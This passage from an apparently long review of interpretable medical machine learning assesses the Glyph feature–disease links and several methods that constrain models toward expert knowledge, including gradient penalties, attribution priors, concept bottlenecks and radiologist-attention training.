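The OPTIMA test would expose a blood-handling artefact only if OPTIMA did not have the same difference in handling between patients and controls. The team also applied their final model to people with and without Parkinson's disease. Its AUROC was 0.51, which they take as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's disease. This test would also serve as a negative control for blood handling, but only if the Parkinson's study handled patients' and controls' blood as differently as the Alzheimer's study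 may have.

A laboratory could settle much of this by taking several tubes from each person, delaying some on purpose and measuring how much the 11 values change. Larger groups would reduce the statistical uncertainty, and Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades is also being used in a clinical study at 15 British sites. GEN also says the model has "demonstrated" that fragment length is a new class of marker, but the evidence from 25 people doesn't support a claim that strong.

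### Glyph and 604,185 possible links

The newest case began with 4,285 candidate features instead of one. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, obtained them by applying sparse autoencoders to three models that had processed abdominal scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results. They tested each feature against 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan, which makes 604,185 possible links.

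To allow for so many tests, Holland and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 604,185 = 0.000000083

The researchers kept the 4,463 links below this threshold in which the feature went with a higher risk of disease. These links involved 397 features, and almost none of them are likely to be due to chance. They then looked for the same links in three other groups of patients, using a more lenient threshold that allows 5% false discoveries.

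| Group | Patients | Links tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients, original site | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| First outside site | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Second outside site, in another state | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The second outside site had too few laboratory results to test links based on them. Its lower replication rate does not mean that the other links are false. A feature for metastatic cancer had 32 links, including one with severe wasting. About 80% of these replicated in each of the first two groups, but none replicated at the second outside site. Advanced cancer surely causes wasting there too, and Holland and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how hospitals code diagnoses.

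Most of the links are well known, such as the one between a scarred liver and later liver cancer, but some expected ones were missing. For example, features for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of heart disease, although cholesterol is an established cause. The researchers suggest that many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. If so, the mismatch is an artefact of treatment.

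#### How much survives adjustment?

Sometimes a feature predicts a disease only because it is a sign of severe illness in general. To check for this, the researchers chose up to ten other features as possible confounders for each link between a feature and a disease, along with age, sex, race, BMI, alcohol use and smoking. They predicted both the feature and the disease from these variables and tested whether the unexplained parts were still related. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 links (26.8%) passed this test at the original site.

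| Feature | Diseases linked before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pattern near the liver | 96 | 52 |
| Low blood cell counts | 89 | 45 |
| Blocked bile flow | 87 | 49 |
| Fluid in the abdomen | 68 | 14 |

The drop for fluid in the abdomen makes medical sense, because several serious illnesses cause fluid to build up there. But some of the 73% of links that disappeared may not have been spurious, since some of the ten features may be mediators. Holland and colleagues tried to exclude mediators by leaving out features too closely correlated with the marker, and they report that the results were sensitive to the cutoff they chose.

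The unexplained pattern, called I87, is the most intriguing candidate for a discovery. It comes from the scans, and its links before adjustment replicated at rates of 95%, 97% and 76% in the three other groups. It often appears in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither that nor liver disease fully accounts for its links. The researchers suggest that the model may have found a sign of disease that radiologists don't recognise.

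I87's links with 96 of 141 diseases, spread across every disease group, are also a reason for doubt. A marker of general frailty would produce this pattern, and so would a trace of how hospitals scan their sickest patients, which could easily be similar at all the sites. Checking whether I87 varies with the scanner, the contrast dye or the patient's ward would be a useful next step. Another scan feature, which predicted sepsis, became clearer when the researchers looked at the images. They saw severely swollen, fluid-filled bowels that the radiologists' reports did not consistently mention. Earlier research had linked blocked bowels to infection.

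#### Does Glyph do better than published markers?

Holland and colleagues used an AI agent to search 342,647 papers for known markers of 21 diseases. The agent found 411 markers that they could test in their own data. For each disease, they compared the ten best published markers with the ten best Glyph features, choosing both sets at the original site.

| Measure in other patients | Glyph features | Published markers |
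|---|---|---|
| Share of links that replicated | 64.8% | 41.2% |
| Median odds ratio after adjustment | 1.31 | 1.16 |

Adding ten Glyph features to all the published markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for some diseases, such as sepsis (0.673 to 0.706), and absent for others, including dementia and Alzheimer's disease.

The comparison somewhat favours Glyph because its features come from people having abdominal scans, like the patients in the test, while many published markers come from other kinds of patients. The result also shows only that Glyph's features add information to the markers the agent found. Several of the "new" predictors of one type of heart failure, such as an enlarged spleen and a build-up of urea in the blood, are familiar signs of illness. Their absence from a list of published markers is a reason to search further, but cardiologists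 may already know of the link.

Another problem, which replication cannot solve, is that all the sites identified diseases from diagnosis codes. Holland and colleagues accept that some links may reflect disease that was already present but not yet recorded. Patients with a worrying scan also tend to have more appointments and tests, which gives doctors more chances to diagnose something else.

### How the five compare

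| Case | Confirmation in other data | Did researchers change the suspected cause? | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPNet | Another method found the rhythm | Yes, in one region of the genome | Does moving a motif change binding? |
| P-NET | Other researchers confirmed the gene's role | Yes, in cells and animals | Would blocking MDM4 help patients? |
| Knee pain | Other centres in the same project | No | What does the network see? |
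| Fragment length | 25 people | No | Did blood handling differ? |
| Glyph | Three further groups of patients | No | Do the new links reflect general illness or care? |

BPNet has the best evidence for a rule that biologists had not established, although its editing experiment and its spacing rule are often easy to confuse. The best evidence that a suggestion was worth following up comes from P-NET. Both teams could intervene because their claims concerned single genes or motifs in cells that grow in a laboratory. Researchers would have to identify an unnamed pattern in a knee X-ray before they could test it this way.

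Glyph's evidence comes from tens of thousands of patients, while the evidence for fragment length comes from about a hundred. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Glyph's links as a group, but artefacts are harder to rule out because hospitals share habits of testing and coding. The evidence for any single new link, such as one of I87's, is weaker than the overall replication rates suggest, because those rates include many links that doctors already knew. The fragment-length result is the least certain of the five, because neither chance nor an artefact has been convincingly ruled out.

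The successes are also weak evidence of how often such suggestions are right. Elmarakeby and colleagues followed up MDM4 in depth, and Avsec and colleagues edited a single region that they had chosen for its clear pattern. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to test a random sample of a model's surprising suggestions and compare the results with those for genes or regions that it ranked low. The comparison is needed because removing any one of many genes slows the growth of cancer cells, just as many random sets of genes predict survival in breast cancer.

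## Should a model be made to agree with the experts?

Developers can build expert knowledge into a model's training, or edit the finished model, so that it agrees with the experts. This can remove an artefact that would cause errors at another hospital. But it can also remove a real finding, such as the information about pain in knee X-rays, because the usual methods suppress disagreement whatever its cause.

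### Penalising forbidden inputs

To train a neural network, a computer adjusts its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss that grows when the network relies on inputs an expert has marked as irrelevant:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ (Σₖ log pₙₖ)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

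- The first term penalises wrong answers. Here pₙₖ is the predicted probability that case n belongs to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
- The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked input j as irrelevant for case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities change when that input changes slightly.
- The third term discourages large weights θ, which is a common guard against fitting noise.

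The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

Suppose a model with two classes gives a hospital tag a weight of 3 in its running total and predicts a risk p of 90%. The derivative is (1 − 2p) times the weight, or −0.8 × 3 = −2.4, and its square is 5.76. Cutting the weight to 1 would reduce the square to 0.64 if the prediction stayed the same. The penalty is zero when p is 50%, so the model can also reduce it by making less confident predictions.

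Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network recognised 55% of the test digits, compared with 96% when there were no squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares brought its accuracy back to 96%.

In another experiment, the images were small coloured grids that could be classified correctly by either of two rules, one based on the corners and the other on the top row. Ordinary networks always learned the corner rule, but when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top row. The corner rule was valid, but the penalty stopped the network from using it, just as it had with the grey squares.

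### Do the penalties help at other hospitals?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tried this penalty and several alternatives on chest X-rays. In one task, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from a Spanish collection and 90% of those without came from an American one. The test images had the opposite pattern. A second task, detecting pneumonia, used the direction of the X-ray beam instead of the source collection. The permitted region in the first task was a circle that excluded the image's edges; in the second, it was the area inside radiologists' boxes.

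GradMask penalises the network when forbidden pixels affect the difference between the two classes' scores. ActDiff trains the network to have the same internal activity whether or not the pixels outside the region are scrambled. The table gives the AUC on test images after training on data with and without a misleading link.

| Training method | Heart, misleading link | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, misleading link | Pneumonia, no link |
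|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The original penalty did not help in either task. One possible reason is that, unlike GradMask's penalty, it vanishes for predictions near 50%. ActDiff improved performance when there was a misleading link but made it much worse when there was none. The gains may be overestimated, because the researchers tuned every method on images with the same reversed pattern as the test images. A developer preparing a model for an unfamiliar hospital would not have such images.

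Models that predicted better did not reliably agree more with the experts. ActDiff had the highest AUC on the misleading pneumonia task, but its attributions overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes than the ordinary network's did (an IoU of 0.02 versus 0.05, using integrated gradients).

Training a model to focus on the regions experts mark can leave its predictions little better. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalised heat maps that fell outside radiologists' boxes, separately for each of 14 abnormalities. In one network, the share of the heat map inside the correct boxes rose from 14% to 63%, but the F1 score rose only from 0.690 to 0.692. In three others, the share rose from 5–10% to 40–57%, while F1 improved slightly in two and fell in one. The researchers trained each version once and tested it on images from the same collection, so the effect at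 other hospitals is unknown.

They also used the same heat-map method for training and scoring, and acknowledge that a better match does not prove the networks rely on the right regions. Because the training directly rewarded agreement with radiologists, that agreement is no longer evidence that a network has learned the disease.

### Priors on attributions

A less rigid approach is to tell the model what kinds of input tend to matter. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, trained a second network, g, to predict each gene's importance from facts about it, such as whether it is known to regulate other genes. The main network minimises

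prediction error + λ Σₙ Σⱼ |φₙⱼ − g(mⱼ)|

where φₙⱼ is the attribution of gene j for patient n, and mⱼ is the list of facts about the gene. The two networks learn together, so nobody has to say in advance how much each fact should count.

| Mean squared error | Alzheimer's protein level | Leukaemia drug response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary penalty on large weights | 0.74 | 0.84 |
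| Prior based on random numbers | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Prior based on facts about genes | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The facts themselves seem to have helped, since random numbers did not give the same gain. But a standard penalty on large weights alone gave about a third of the improvement in the first task and two-thirds in the second. The test samples came from the same studies as the training samples, so these results don't show whether the prior helps on data from other studies.

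### Constraining a direction or editing a curve

Experts are often surer of an effect's direction than of its size, so a developer can require only that the predicted risk never falls as an input rises. Where the data conflict with this rule, the best permitted fit is usually flat. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in their nineties die, but only one of ten patients over 100. A model with the constraint gives both groups the pooled rate of 31/110, or 28%. This raises the estimate for the older group from 10% and hardly changes the estimate for the younger one. The correction is sensible if the drop after 100 is due to chance, as it may have been in the pneumonia model.

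But the constraint would not fix the asthma pattern. With the invented rates used earlier, it would raise the estimate for patients with asthma from 6% to at most 10%, no better than setting the asthma term to zero.

Constraining a feature's effect to the textbook direction can also make an accurate model worse, as it would for BMI in the diabetes simulation by Martin and Haufe.

In an additive model such as the one by Caruana and colleagues, each input has its own curve, so an expert can flatten or redraw one curve after training without changing the others. Anyone can see the change and undo it. But the edited model will usually score worse on records from the same hospital. If 6% of patients with asthma die there and the edited model predicts 10%, the correction is scored as an error. To find out whether the edit was right, researchers need data from a place that treats these patients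 differently.

### Forcing predictions through expert concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that experts recognise, then bases its diagnosis on those findings alone. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents one for chest X-rays, called XpertXAI. A radiologist took about 20 minutes to supply the terms for its 17 concepts, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart". A network scores the concepts in each image, and a decision tree turns the scores into a diagnosis.

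XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.866, compared with 0.740 for an ordinary network and 0.792 for a model that chose its own concepts. When the researchers replaced the decision tree with a small neural network, the score fell to 0.688. The size of the gain is doubtful because the ordinary network's F1 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731), the two figures that F1 combines. That is impossible if the researchers averaged all three in the same way. They tested the models only on X-rays from the collection used for training.

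A bottleneck limits a model to the features on the experts' list. The knee network picked up information about pain that 19 standard X-ray features did not contain, so a model restricted to those features would have missed it. Artefacts can still affect the predictions, because the network that scores "mass" could be responding to a hospital tag.

### Training on radiologists' attention

Experts can also supply examples of how they work instead of rules. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists in 71 countries as they reasoned aloud about X-rays and used a cursor to trace the areas they were considering. They trained one model on the reasoning alone and another on the reasoning and the traced positions, then tested both models on two outside collections.

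| Correct on outside X-rays | Reasoning only | Reasoning and attention |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 52.3% | 62.7% |
| First collection, normal | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| First collection, diseased | 52.7% | 59.3% |
| Second collection, normal | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Second collection, diseased | 45.3% | 49.3% |

About four-fifths of the gain came from normal X-rays in the second collection, where the first model often wrongly reported disease. But the model did not become more like the radiologists, as the average correlation between its heat maps and their attention fell from 0.083 to −0.004. The heat maps may not be faithful for this kind of model, or the positions may have helped in some other way. A version trained on random positions would show whether it mattered where the radiologists had looked.

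### When are the experts right?

The best argument for constraints is that experts know how hospitals produce their records, so before anyone has data from a second hospital, they can recognise a pattern that will not transfer. In expert-augmented machine learning, removing the rules that clinicians disputed most slightly improved performance at another hospital. Correct knowledge can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. In the coloured-grid experiment, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant.

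An artefact and a real finding can look equally wrong to an expert. If dermatologists marked all the skin around a mole as irrelevant, the penalty would remove the influence of the camera's colour tint, but also the influence of brown spots, which may be a real sign of sun damage.

Experts may also trust a model for the wrong reason. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students X-rays of pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each came with a heat map that highlighted either the right or the wrong area, and a score that rated the map as either very faithful to the model or hardly faithful at all. Participants said how strongly they would recommend the model, from −2 to 2. These are the average changes in their ratings:

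| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right area, faithful map | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Wrong to right area, unfaithful map | +1.11 | 0 |
| Unfaithful to faithful, right area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Unfaithful to faithful, wrong area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the doctors' first two figures were significant after correction for 36 tests. The first reflects a reasonable judgement, since a faithful map of the wrong area is a good reason to doubt a model. The second reflects a mistake, because doctors trusted the model more when an unfaithful map matched their knowledge, even though such a map gives almost no information about the model.

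Han and colleagues conclude that lay people's trust depends on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for that is weaker. None of the students' changes was significant in the X-ray task. When doctors played the lay role, in a task about telling male butterflies from female ones, only one of their two changes was significant. Students who had just learned how to tell the butterflies apart responded much as the doctors had to the X-rays, so this bias does not require years of training. The experiments used invented maps and scores, and real explanations are rarely so clear-cut.

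The doctors' bias is another reason to finish the faithfulness tests before asking experts for a review. Researchers could also measure their own reviewers' bias by mixing in heat maps from an untrained network and counting how many the reviewers accept.

Plausibility may be a poor guide even for an unbiased reviewer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly two networks' heat maps were concentrated on the chest in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* At the American hospital that supplied the training data, this concentration hardly distinguished correct from false reports of disease (AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52). In Vietnam, it was somewhat informative for one of the networks (0.62), but that network's confidence was a better guide (0.69).

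In Vietnam, 57% of that network's reports of disease were false. Keeping the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50%. At the American hospital, selecting by plausibility slightly raised the false share. The study does not rule out a benefit from expert review, because a radiologist could check more finely whether the map covers the abnormality itself.

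### Keeping an unconstrained copy

A compromise is to train an unconstrained model first, diagnose each mismatch, and then constrain a second copy only where the pattern proves to be an artefact. Researchers can keep looking for real findings in the first copy and test both copies at a hospital where the artefact is absent. If the unconstrained copy does better there, the constraint has probably removed something useful.

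One unconstrained copy may still miss a valid pattern, so Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. After training each model, they mark the inputs it relied on most as irrelevant before training the next, and they stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. This method found both rules in the coloured grids. With the digits, the second network did not rely on the grey squares, although no person had marked them as irrelevant, but a later network used them again in some cases. An expert can then compare several accurate models instead of accepting or rejecting a single one.

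Some mismatches will remain undecided, and a hospital may have to act before the answer is known. If q is the probability that a pattern is an artefact, constraining it does less expected harm when

q × (harm of leaving an artefact in) > (1 − q) × (harm of removing a real finding)

If leaving an artefact in would do four times as much harm as losing a real finding, the hospital should constrain the pattern whenever q, the probability that it is an artefact, is above 0.2. The ratio could easily be that high for a model that decides which pneumonia patients to send home. In a laboratory searching for drug targets, a false lead wastes an experiment, but a lost finding may never come up again, so it makes sense to keep the pattern and test it.
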